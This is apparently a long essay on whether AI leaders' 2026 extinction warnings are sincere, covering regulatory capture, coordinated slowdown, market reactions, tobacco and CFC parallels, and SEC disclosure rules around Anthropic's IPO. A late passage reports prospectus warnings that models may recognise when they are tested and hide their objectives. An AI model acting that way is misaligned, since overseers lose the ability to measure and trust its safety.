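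Companies do behave differently when they are sued over harm that has already happened. In 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, which denied responsibility. A company can therefore be frank about a future catastrophe, for which nobody can yet claim damages, and still be defensive about a past death. This is the best evidence for the distraction theory, though it shows only that companies find some dangers easier to admit than others.

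### Rules that small rivals can't afford

The accusation politicians repeat most is regulatory capture. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has often made it, and he blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a related complaint, that fear of superintelligence is making the industry less transparent and more consolidated.

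Large companies can gain from a rule because much of the cost of obeying it is the same for companies of every size. Suppose that testing, audits and lawyers cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the sales of one that takes in $100 million. The expense may drive the smaller company out of the market, leaving the large one with less competition.

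Open models are even more vulnerable to regulation. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back or monitor what people do with them. A law requiring developers to monitor their models or be able to shut them down could therefore make publishing weights impossible. Olson reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have embraced open models, which are generally cheaper and which businesses can adapt with their own data. Chinese startups made most of the best ones. If the US government banned or restricted those, many American businesses would have to find alternatives, and the frontier developers could gain them as customers.

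A company trying to capture its regulators should want rules that fall most heavily on small firms, and protection for itself in exchange for obeying them. The California bills don't look much like that. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei has also opposed immunity from lawsuits for companies that follow the federal rules. His support for bills against Chinese AI fits the theory better, although somebody who feared an authoritarian government with powerful AI would support them too.

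OpenAI's lobbying fits even less well with the idea that a company wants strict rules to get rid of its competitors. The company fought SB 1047 and asked the White House for relief from state laws, which looks more like an ordinary business trying to avoid regulation.

The political moment was also poor for capture, which needs a government willing to do favors for the companies that ask for rules. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News, and Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of capture for some time. But a company that expected a different Congress after the November elections might have been willing to wait.

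### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere people and self-interested people can support the same rule. His example was laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, particularly on Sunday. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public, which the bootleggers could hardly have done.

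The two groups didn't need to meet, and neither needed to lie. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes AI regulation, applied the story to AI in 2023. In his version, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. A chief executive could easily be both, because he can fear a technology and also notice that a rule would help his company.

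Finding a bootlegger therefore tells us very little about whether the Baptists are right. Who made money from closing the liquor stores on Sundays doesn't determine whether closing them was a good idea.

The bootlegger's influence is easier to find in the details of a rule. When Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmentalists wanted less sulfur in the air, and eastern coal producers, whose coal was high in sulfur, wanted to keep their customers. As Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described in a 1981 book, new power stations had to install expensive equipment to remove sulfur even if they burned cleaner coal from the West, so they had much less reason to choose it over eastern coal.

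So it makes sense to check an AI law, including its rules for choosing inspectors, for clauses that help the leading companies without making AI much safer. Anthropic has suggested METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, as a possible embedded evaluator, and Olson reports that skeptics object to financial and personal ties between METR and the company. A company that helped choose its own inspector could get credit for openness while giving up little. Using independent inspectors or a government agency would remove that advantage and keep any safety benefit of the inspections.

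Some opponents of AI regulation also stand to profit from their position. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down, and venture capitalists have startups to protect. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that much of the campaign to portray AI safety as a corporate plot comes from industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. He accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve skepticism. But if we dismissed every argument that would make somebody money, we would also have to dismiss most of the case against regulation.

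### Keeping the lead

Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also pointed out several times that a slowdown arranged by the frontier developers could preserve their lead. This differs from capture because it would work even if complying with the rules cost nothing.

AI companies could also save a lot of money by slowing down together. Suppose that two companies each spend $30 billion a year on training and share the market equally. If both cut their spending by $10 billion, neither falls behind, so each keeps its customers and is $10 billion better off. If only one cuts, it loses, say, $15 billion in sales to its rival and ends up $5 billion worse off. Two companies that cared only about profit would therefore call for a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone, and so would a leader who fears a catastrophe but thinks stopping alone is useless.

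Cigarette companies were once in this position. In 1969 they offered to take their advertisements off American television and radio together if Congress protected them from antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of agreement between competitors. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies then spent less on advertising, and new brands became harder to publicize. Amodei is likewise asking the government to help with the legal obstacles to an agreement between competitors.

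Amodei comes close to conceding the point about profit when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may mean only that nobody who slowed down would lose out to a company that didn't, which any workable agreement would have to ensure. But a company that is ahead would also keep its advantage. By his own account, then, asking for coordinated pacing doesn't go against Anthropic's interest, so it shouldn't get the extra credibility that a statement against interest would.

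A believer and a profiteer might still want different kinds of limit. If the leader's AI model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 80, a ceiling of 110 lets the rival catch up, while a rule that nobody may improve by more than 10 points a year keeps the rival 20 points behind for as long as it lasts. Somebody worried only about catastrophe should be fairly happy for rivals to catch up below a safe ceiling, but somebody protecting a lead should insist on the yearly limit. Amodei has asked for limits on the *rate* of unchecked progress, which is closer to the version that protects a lead. He has another reason to prefer that version, since a ceiling would also let Chinese developers catch up.

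Others expect a slowdown to shrink the lead rather than freeze it. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, the technology analyst Dan Ives wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, software companies, Meta and other developers would use the time to close the gap, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. He added that China wasn't slowing. Ives was describing a slowdown by two companies, whereas the frozen-lead theory needs one that binds everybody. The leaders would therefore risk their lead if they slowed down alone before the rules were in place, so doing that would be much better evidence of sincerity than another call for coordination.

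### What share prices did on 14 September

Monday 14 September was investors' first chance to react to Amodei's essay. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports most of the day's closing figures, and *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (CBS News, 2026) gives Micron's.

| Share or index | Change on the day | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
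| SoftBank | −10.7% | Major investor in OpenAI |
| Micron | −5.3% | Makes memory chips |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Makes the chips that train AI models |
| Kospi (South Korean index) | −3.3% | Samsung and SK Hynix, both chipmakers, dominate it |
| SpaceX | −2% | Owns xAI |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% | Many technology companies |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Large American companies in general |
| Adobe | +5.3% | Software that AI might replace |
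| Intuit | +5.5% | Software that AI might replace |
| Autodesk | +7.8% | Software that AI might replace |

The fall was small for the market as a whole. The S&P 500 often moves by half a per cent on uneventful days, and more of its shares rose than fell that day. The Nasdaq was down 1.3 per cent early in the day but recovered more than half of that loss.

Other bad news arrived at the same time. Oil approached $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5 per cent for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). But expensive oil and higher interest rates should hurt most companies, so the talk of a slowdown better explains why chipmakers fell while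 software companies jumped. AI shares were already under pressure because investors worried that they cost too much, and SoftBank had a further problem because Altman had said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not list until 2027. WGAU's *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026) reported that AI shares were steadier by Tuesday.

AI shares fell after the call for pacing, which counts against the theory that it was a trick to raise their price. Supporters of the theory can reply that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet listed, so nobody could see what happened to their value. The damage to chipmakers may even have been good for companies that buy chips. On Monday morning Alphabet's shares rose almost 2 per cent and Meta's about 1.4 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big technology companies could stop building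 data centers and collect the returns from the ones they have.

The frozen-lead theory would predict Alphabet's rise, because Google is one of the leaders. But it would also predict a fall for Meta, which has been trying to catch up. Luria's explanation accounts for both companies' results. The software companies' gains are also weak evidence against the idea that a slowdown would be good for frontier developers. Investors seem to have thought that Adobe and Intuit would lose fewer customers to AI, and AI companies would otherwise have gained those customers.

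We shouldn't read much into one day's price moves. Luria himself doubted that the slowdown was real, because no company had announced that it would stop training models. If investors agreed with him, prices moved much less than they would in a real slowdown.

Two more months of warnings also didn't get Anthropic an unexpectedly good price. Olson reported in September that it was seeking to raise $100 billion, but it raised $81.3 billion in November. The wider market was weak by then, so the warnings may not have caused the shortfall.

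### A reputation for caution

The fifth theory is the least sinister, and Anthropic more or less accepts it. Amodei writes that he and his colleagues wanted to prove that a cautious company could also succeed in business, and to get its rivals to compete on safety. Quartz wrote that his January 2026 essay "also reads as a positioning statement". In September, ABC News reported that AI companies were using the debate to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed money from investors.

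A reputation for being careful could help a company win customers such as banks and hospitals, for whom a misbehaving model would be very expensive. It could also attract researchers who worry about AI and might otherwise refuse to work on it. A company interested only in the reputation would favor precautions that outsiders can see and avoid any that seriously delayed its products. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) thought this was happening at Anthropic. He called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that the company was reining in its development.

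It would count against the theory if a company gave up a lot for a precaution that few people would ever hear about, or admitted something that worried its customers. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence is an admission of that kind, though it came from an employee. Coxon's resignation shows that the strategy can also harm the company, because people recruited for taking the danger seriously may resign and say publicly that the company isn't careful enough.

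Unlike the other motives, this one could make AI safer even if the leaders were complete cynics. Restaurants keep their kitchens clean partly because they would otherwise lose customers, and we don't much mind whether the owner cares about hygiene. But diners can read an inspector's report, whereas customers can't see how an AI company trains its models. For now, the company can get much of the benefit just by looking careful.

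### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander thinks the hype, distraction and capture theories are clearly false. One of his reasons is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Another is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell.

Amodei's part in the 2013 debate on superintelligence is the clearest example, but Alexander also describes what Amodei did in 2017 as an OpenAI employee. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Amodei said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, that year to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to the company's executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley later recalled in The New Yorker that Greg Brockman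 kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

Amodei was arguing for coordination nine years before Anthropic's IPO, and the colleague who was thinking about money saw no profit in it. That counts against the idea that Amodei invented the proposal to protect his company's lead.

Other leaders also warned about AI early, though some of their warnings are better evidence of sincerity than others. Shane Legg wrote about the danger of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Musk said in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, the year before he helped to found OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By May he was proposing an AI project to Musk, and they announced OpenAI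 in December. A cynic could say that Altman gave his warning to help launch an AI project, but nobody could plausibly say that of Legg in 2008.

Alexander's remaining argument is that these would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. This is a good argument. A company that tells everyone its product might kill them risks a government ban, and there are safer ways to advertise software. If it wants to shut out small competitors, it can call for licensing on the ordinary grounds of privacy or fraud, without making people wonder why it stays in business.

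However, a warning can be profitable without anybody planning it. Suppose a hundred people start AI companies with a hundred different opinions about the danger. Some opinions will attract good researchers and generous investors, and ten years later the people who hold them will run the biggest companies. They could all be sincere, and money would still have influenced which opinions we hear from the top of the industry. The early records are a good reply to the claim that the leaders are lying, but they don't show that commercial interest played no part in making these particular people so prominent.

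### Why the warnings grew louder in 2026

A statement from 2013 also can't explain why Amodei raised the alarm in September 2026. He had believed in the danger for more than a decade, and for most of that time he didn't ask anyone to slow down, so something else must have changed.

Amodei points to the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which people outside Anthropic could at least partly check. His critics can point out that two companies were also preparing to list, Congress was facing elections in November, and the public was turning against AI. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to describe its risks. Coxon's resignation, too, forced Anthropic to say something. Samrat X and Sharma note that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that he published his essay four days after the resignation.

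All of this happened within about four months, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right, and they could all be partly right. A leader who had worried for years might have spoken out when the evidence got worse, and might have chosen that week because a former employee was getting so much news coverage.

The leaders' statements after their incentives change are more useful. If the warnings were marketing for the IPO, as Marcus suspected, they should have faded after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. But in his second essay, published late that month, Amodei asked for a binding law with speed limits. This is only modest evidence against the marketing theory, because a listed company still cares about its share price and insiders usually have to wait some months after an IPO before they can sell. His statements in late 2027 will be more informative.

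### Cigarettes and CFCs

Companies usually deny that their products are dangerous. In January 1954, American cigarette makers bought advertisements in more than 400 newspapers saying they believed their products were not harmful to health. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". As late as 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

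The AI companies' openness is surprising given this record, and it counts somewhat in favor of their sincerity. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because cigarette companies had more to lose by admitting danger. The danger made their product worse, and an admission would have given evidence to smokers who were suing. An AI model that can break into computers is probably also good at useful work, and human extinction hasn't happened, so nobody can yet sue over it.

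The tobacco company Philip Morris eventually changed sides. In 1999 it acknowledged on its website that scientists agreed smoking causes cancer, and it went on to lobby for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate cigarettes. Congress passed a law giving the agency that power in 2009, with the support of major public-health groups. Rival companies called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder for competitors to win smokers from Philip Morris's leading brand. The public-health groups were the Baptists in this case and Philip Morris was the bootlegger. Both were fairly open about what they wanted, and the danger of smoking was beyond dispute.

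DuPont's history with CFCs is closer to the AI case, because the danger was to everybody and scientists were still arguing about it. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard. It then helped organise the industry's opposition to further rules, and around 1980 it cut back its search for substitutes.

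In September 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs. By then it knew of promising substitutes, but they weren't ready for sale and would cost more. Hardly anybody would have bought them while CFCs were legal. A limit would create a market for them, and DuPont had a good chance of leading it. Governments agreed on the first limits in Montreal in 1987.

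In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to honor the company's old promise. Later that month, a panel of scientists convened under NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Amodei's promise to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely has the same form as DuPont's. DuPont took fourteen years to decide that the evidence was good enough, and by then it had another product to sell.

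AI companies have no substitute of that kind. The nearest thing is a more carefully built model, which Anthropic says it sells. If Anthropic resembles DuPont, it should push hardest for rules it can already meet more cheaply than its competitors. Its support for SB 53 fits that pattern, because the bill required safety plans that Anthropic was already publishing.

DuPont's interest in the limits didn't make them a mistake. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066, largely because of the treaty.

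## What the law makes a company say before it sells shares

A company that sells shares to the American public must warn investors about anything important that could go wrong, whatever its leaders believe. Other rules limit how it can promote itself before the sale. Both sets of rules matter for judging what Anthropic and its leaders said in 2026, because a warning that lawyers would have insisted on anyway is poor evidence that the leaders believe it.

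### What counts as a risk factor

The SEC has required companies to disclose risk factors in offerings since 1982, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The current rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires them to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect.

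By that test, even a very unlikely catastrophe can be material. If a company is worth $2 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $2 billion. But risk factors are meant to warn people that they might lose money, and human extinction would also kill them. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) suggested that competent lawyers could call extinction either the most material risk factor ever filed or "a category error".

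Item 105 also requires a company to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares, as the text on FindLaw shows. A company that warns that AI might kill everyone must also describe the lawsuits, regulation and loss of reputation that would hurt shareholders. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's prospectus does this. The rule would produce this dry style whether or not executives mean their warnings, so the style isn't a sign that they are insincere.

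Risk factors have also grown very long. In February 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, noted that regulators once imagined they would take up two or three pages (Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole, 2026, *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules*). Anthropic's fill 93 of 335 pages, and SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250.

### Leaving a danger out

Companies write so much partly because of section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed. They don't have to prove anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing they investigated and had reasonable grounds to believe the filing, but the company can't use this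 defense.

Silence is usually safer for a company that isn't selling shares. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule. It contrasted that rule with section 11, which does cover a failure to mention a subject at all. Investors who buy existing Alphabet shares on the stock market generally have to sue under the anti-fraud rule and show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. Alphabet therefore has less legal reason than Anthropic to write about extinction, so if it wrote less, that wouldn't show that Hassabis was less worried than Amodei.

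Sincerity does matter legally in one respect. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts made the opinion misleading. So if Anthropic wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate while its leaders privately thought otherwise, investors could sue. In practice, lawsuits test the sincerity of reassurances much more than that of warnings, since shareholders sue when they lose money and would rarely have a case against a company for being too gloomy.

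A company also can't protect itself by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. Before its IPO in 2012, Facebook warned that people's move to mobile phones might hurt its revenue. Investors sued, saying the move already had, and Facebook settled in 2018 for $35 million. Alphabet paid $350 million in 2024 to settle a similar claim about a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+, although that case didn't involve an IPO. An AI company therefore has a reason to tell investors about serious incidents that have happened, as well as hypothetical ones. Accounts of real incidents are more useful to the public than hypothetical warnings, because outsiders can often check them.

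Section 11 caps damages at the difference between what the investor paid, up to the offer price, and what the shares were worth when the investor sued or sold. Anthropic's offer price was $83, so an investor who paid $97 on the first day and then saw the shares fall to $83 could recover nothing. If the shares fell to $60, the investor could recover at most $23 a share, and less if Anthropic proved that part of the fall had another cause.

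Investors must also sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. Anthropic's liability under section 11 will therefore end in November 2029. That period covers the six to twelve months in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet, but not most of the decade in which Hubinger sees a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

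### Gloomy forecasts are safer than hopeful ones

Congress gave companies some protection for their forecasts in 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company usually isn't liable to private investors for a forecast that turns out wrong if it labelled the statement as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements". The protection applies only to companies that already report to the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. The SEC considered extending it to IPOs but declined, explaining in the Federal Register's *Securities Offering Reform* (2005) that companies going public are generally untested.

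Rose's *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* connects this exclusion with companies' reluctance to publish financial projections when they go public. Investors can use a prediction of huge profits against a company if the profits don't arrive, whereas a prediction of disaster helps the company's defense if the disaster happens. Under the courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which does apply to IPOs, specific warnings can also protect a company from liability for a hopeful statement. A company that wants to tell investors that AI will transform medicine therefore has a reason to put some frightening passages in the same document.

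### When a warning pays for itself

A company that cared only about money would include a risk factor if

*p* × *D* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that investors would successfully sue over its omission, *D* is the damages they would win and *S* is the sales the company would lose by mentioning it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and section 11 caps damages at roughly that sum. If the chance of a successful suit is 1 in 1,000, the company should include the warning unless it would lose more than about $81 million in sales. That is 0.1 per cent of the offering, or about 8 cents on an $83 share.

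The cap overstates the stakes, because investors would win that much only if the shares became worthless and the omission caused the whole loss. Facebook's settlement was about 0.2 per cent of the $16 billion it raised, and the same percentage of Anthropic's offering would be about $180 million. The table shows the most a company should be willing to lose in sales to include the warning.

| Damages if investors win | Chance of a successful suit: 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a successful suit: 1 in 100 |
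|---|---|---|
| $81.3 billion (the cap) | $81 million | $813 million |
| $16.3 billion (a fifth of the sum raised) | $16 million | $163 million |
| $180 million (in proportion to Facebook's settlement) | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |

The amount in the bottom row is tiny for a company of this size. But mentioning extinction would probably have lost Anthropic very few sales, since Amodei had signed a public statement about it three years earlier and potential buyers could have read his essays. Leaving out the danger would have looked strange, and a lawyer could have quoted Hubinger's September post against a prospectus that didn't mention it.

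State of AI argued in September that Anthropic's candor was "about to acquire a price", because a written admission of danger would help anyone who later sued the company. The formula does leave out this cost. People harmed by one of Anthropic's AI systems could use the prospectus to show that the company knew the danger. But they could also use Amodei's essays to show this, so the prospectus added little to the risk. It would have added more for a company whose leaders had never spoken about extinction.

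Extinction creates no liability, because nobody would be left to sue. A company has a legal reason to mention it only because the same passage can cover smaller disasters that leave shareholders and courts in place, such as an AI system wiping a bank's records. A cynical lawyer would therefore write about loss of control in broad terms and include extinction as the extreme case. Section 11 protects only people who buy the shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the prospectus for covering those buyers' risks at great length and including little about the risks to everybody else.

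To continue the earlier worked example, suppose that a company going public would mention extinction with probability 0.99 if its leaders believed in the danger and 0.95 if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so the mention raises the probability that they believe in it only from 67 to 68 per cent. Leaving it out would be much stronger evidence that they don't. The ratio would be 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and the probability would fall from 67 to 29 per cent.

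### Whether risk factors tell investors anything

Atkins has asked whether risk factors are meant to convey what worries managers most or to help companies defend themselves in court, according to Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform*. In a speech quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he said companies catalogue "nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation". If he is right, companies would list many of the same dangers whether or not their managers worried about them. But researchers who have compared the text of risk factors with what happened to the companies have found it more informative than his description suggests.

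In a 2014 paper, John Campbell and four colleagues studied the risk factors that companies disclosed in the first few years after the SEC began requiring them in annual reports in 2005. They sorted the words in these sections by type of risk, such as financial, legal or tax risk, and compared them with the risks each company faced. Riskier companies wrote more, and companies gave more space to the types of risk they were more exposed to. Investors also seemed to use the information, since share volatility and company value reflected it. They concluded that the disclosures were specific to each company and useful.

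Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu reached a less favorable conclusion in 2013. They counted the sentences about risk in companies' annual reports. When the number rose from one year to the next, share prices tended to be more volatile, trading was heavier, and analysts' revised forecasts varied more. Investors reacted, then, and they seem to have become less certain about the company's future. But they reacted less strongly when one company's risk disclosures departed from those of its industry than when disclosures increased across the whole industry. Kravet and Muslu thought this gave some support to critics who call individual companies' disclosures boilerplate.

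These results need not conflict, because a company can describe its real risks in words that its competitors also use, and investors can still learn something when companies across an industry start to worry. In a 2016 paper, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific risk factors were by counting details such as names, places and amounts of money. They found that when risk factors were more specific, the market reacted more strongly and analysts assessed the companies' risks better.

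Investors may also miss information that companies disclose. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared companies' reports with earlier reports from the same companies. Companies that changed the text did worse over the following months, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out. An investor who bet against the companies that changed their text and bought the ones that didn't would have beaten the market by up to 1.88 per cent a month. A risk factor may therefore be informative even if nobody reacts to it.

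All of this research is about annual reports, but Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg (2012) studied prospectuses, using American IPOs from 1996 to 2005. They compared successive drafts of each prospectus to see how much companies added before the sale, and checked which companies investors sued. Companies with stronger disclosure faced fewer lawsuits of every type. Selling the shares cheaply also helped, but only against suits under section 11. Companies appeared to substitute one protection for the other.

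This is the best evidence that the calculation above describes how companies behave. Anthropic seems to have had both protections, since its prospectus was full of warnings and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. The shares would have to fall about 14 per cent from that close before anybody had a loss to recover under section 11. The company may have set the price for other reasons, such as a weak market.

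AI has quickly become a standard risk factor in annual reports. Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and three colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 American companies. The share mentioning AI risks rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. The companies most often cited legal and competitive risks, and many passages were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing about the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found a faster rise among the large companies in the S&P 500, from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025.

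AI did become more important to these companies, so imitation doesn't explain the whole increase. But once most large companies mention AI risk, a mention does little to show whether a company is worried or its lawyers are being careful. This research also can't show whether executives believe AI could cause human extinction. Campbell and colleagues could compare what a company said about its debt with how much it owed, but nobody has a similar measure for the danger of superintelligence.

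Atkins has suggested that the SEC could keep a public list of hazards that most businesses share, which companies wouldn't have to repeat, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. If catastrophic AI were on the list, a company could safely leave it out, so a warning from a company that included it anyway would be more informative. The Norwegian central bank's investment arm, which wants companies to keep providing the detail, argued that investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed to a common danger and what it plans to do about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*.

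### Essays and interviews before the sale

The law is much stricter about what executives tell the public outside the prospectus. Section 5 of the Securities Act forbids a company to offer shares before it files its registration statement. The SEC and the courts treat almost anything meant to raise interest in the company as an offer, according to Pillsbury's *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters*. That can include interviews with the company's officers and publicity about its next product. Lawyers call breaking this rule "gun-jumping", and a company can do it even with a true statement.

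After the filing, the company can make written offers only through a prospectus or certain other documents that meet SEC conditions. A chief executive's live television interview counts as written. If a company breaks these rules, buyers can sue within a year to get their money back with interest.

In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's IPO. The founders had given the interview months earlier, but lawyers and bankers panicked, according to The Information. Google put the interview in its prospectus and warned investors that it might have to buy back their shares.

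Anyone who thinks the warnings were marketing for the IPO is in effect accusing Anthropic of doing what these rules forbid. The June paper, with its figures on Claude's coding, fits that accusation better than the essay about AI destroying the internet, which seems an odd way to sell shares.

Both that paper and Amodei's September essay probably qualified for an exemption anyway. Rule 163A lets a company communicate freely until 30 days before it files, if it doesn't mention the offering and takes reasonable steps to stop the material from spreading further during those 30 days. It can leave an old essay on its website if it dates the essay clearly and doesn't use it to sell shares. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, so the 30 days began on 26 September. Amodei had published his essay two weeks earlier. The confidential draft in June doesn't count,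 because the SEC's staff don't treat a confidential submission as a filing for this purpose.

But in early September, three days before the essay was published, State of AI reported that Anthropic would probably file publicly late that month, which would have put the essay inside the 30 days. Publishing it then wouldn't necessarily have been illegal, because a communication that falls outside the exemption is still allowed if it isn't an offer. But a company that cared only about a smooth sale would have had a good reason to wait. Unless Anthropic had already decided to file later, publishing the essay was a small legal risk, which is slight evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote.

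The rules were looser for some of the people who agreed with him. A company that already reports to the SEC can keep publishing the kinds of forecasts it regularly makes, even while selling new shares. This exemption covered Alphabet, and SpaceX after its listing in June. A company that hasn't yet listed has a narrower exemption, Rule 169, for factual information it regularly gives to customers and others who aren't reading it as investors. Anthropic could therefore keep advertising Claude throughout the autumn, but this exemption wouldn't have covered a new prediction about where AI was heading.

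It is harder to tell whether the exemptions cover Hubinger's post, because they apply only to what a company authorizes or approves. State of AI said that no bank managing a $2 trillion listing would want such a headline about its client. The legal risk is a further, small reason to doubt that Anthropic arranged the post as a stunt.

The same rules make silence hard to interpret. From late September until the shares began trading, lawyers would have advised a chief executive to say as little as possible, whether that executive was terrified of AI or thought the danger was nonsense. Companies usually stay quiet for another 25 days after an IPO, when dealers may still have to give buyers the prospectus. Amodei published his second essay, which called for speed limits, during those 25 days.

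## What Anthropic told investors and what it told everyone else

Disclosure law gave Anthropic a reason to mention extinction in its prospectus whatever its leaders believed, so the mention is weak evidence of their beliefs. The wording could be better evidence, because the same few people described the same danger to governments, the general public and investors between June and November 2026. Honest people change their emphasis from one audience to another, but their estimate of how likely a disaster is and what they would do about it should stay the same.

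### The sentence about extinction

Press coverage of the prospectus concentrated on one sentence, which DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints in full. In it, Anthropic says concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and operate it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

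"Have been raised" doesn't identify who is worried. One worried person at Anthropic is Amodei, whose name is on the filing's cover. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The filing's sentence gives no probability, and "could" would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million.

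The condition about safeguards makes the sentence even milder, because a reader can assume that a careful company will have them. But Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption in other risk factors. It warned that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Its models may also recognize when they are being tested, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in a draft that Reuters saw in September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). Nolan adds that the models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may get worse at measuring how well aligned they are.

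Together, these passages come close to what Hubinger wrote in September: advanced AI might kill everyone if the safeguards are inadequate, and they may well be inadequate. Anthropic stated both points but left investors to connect them.

### What the length shows

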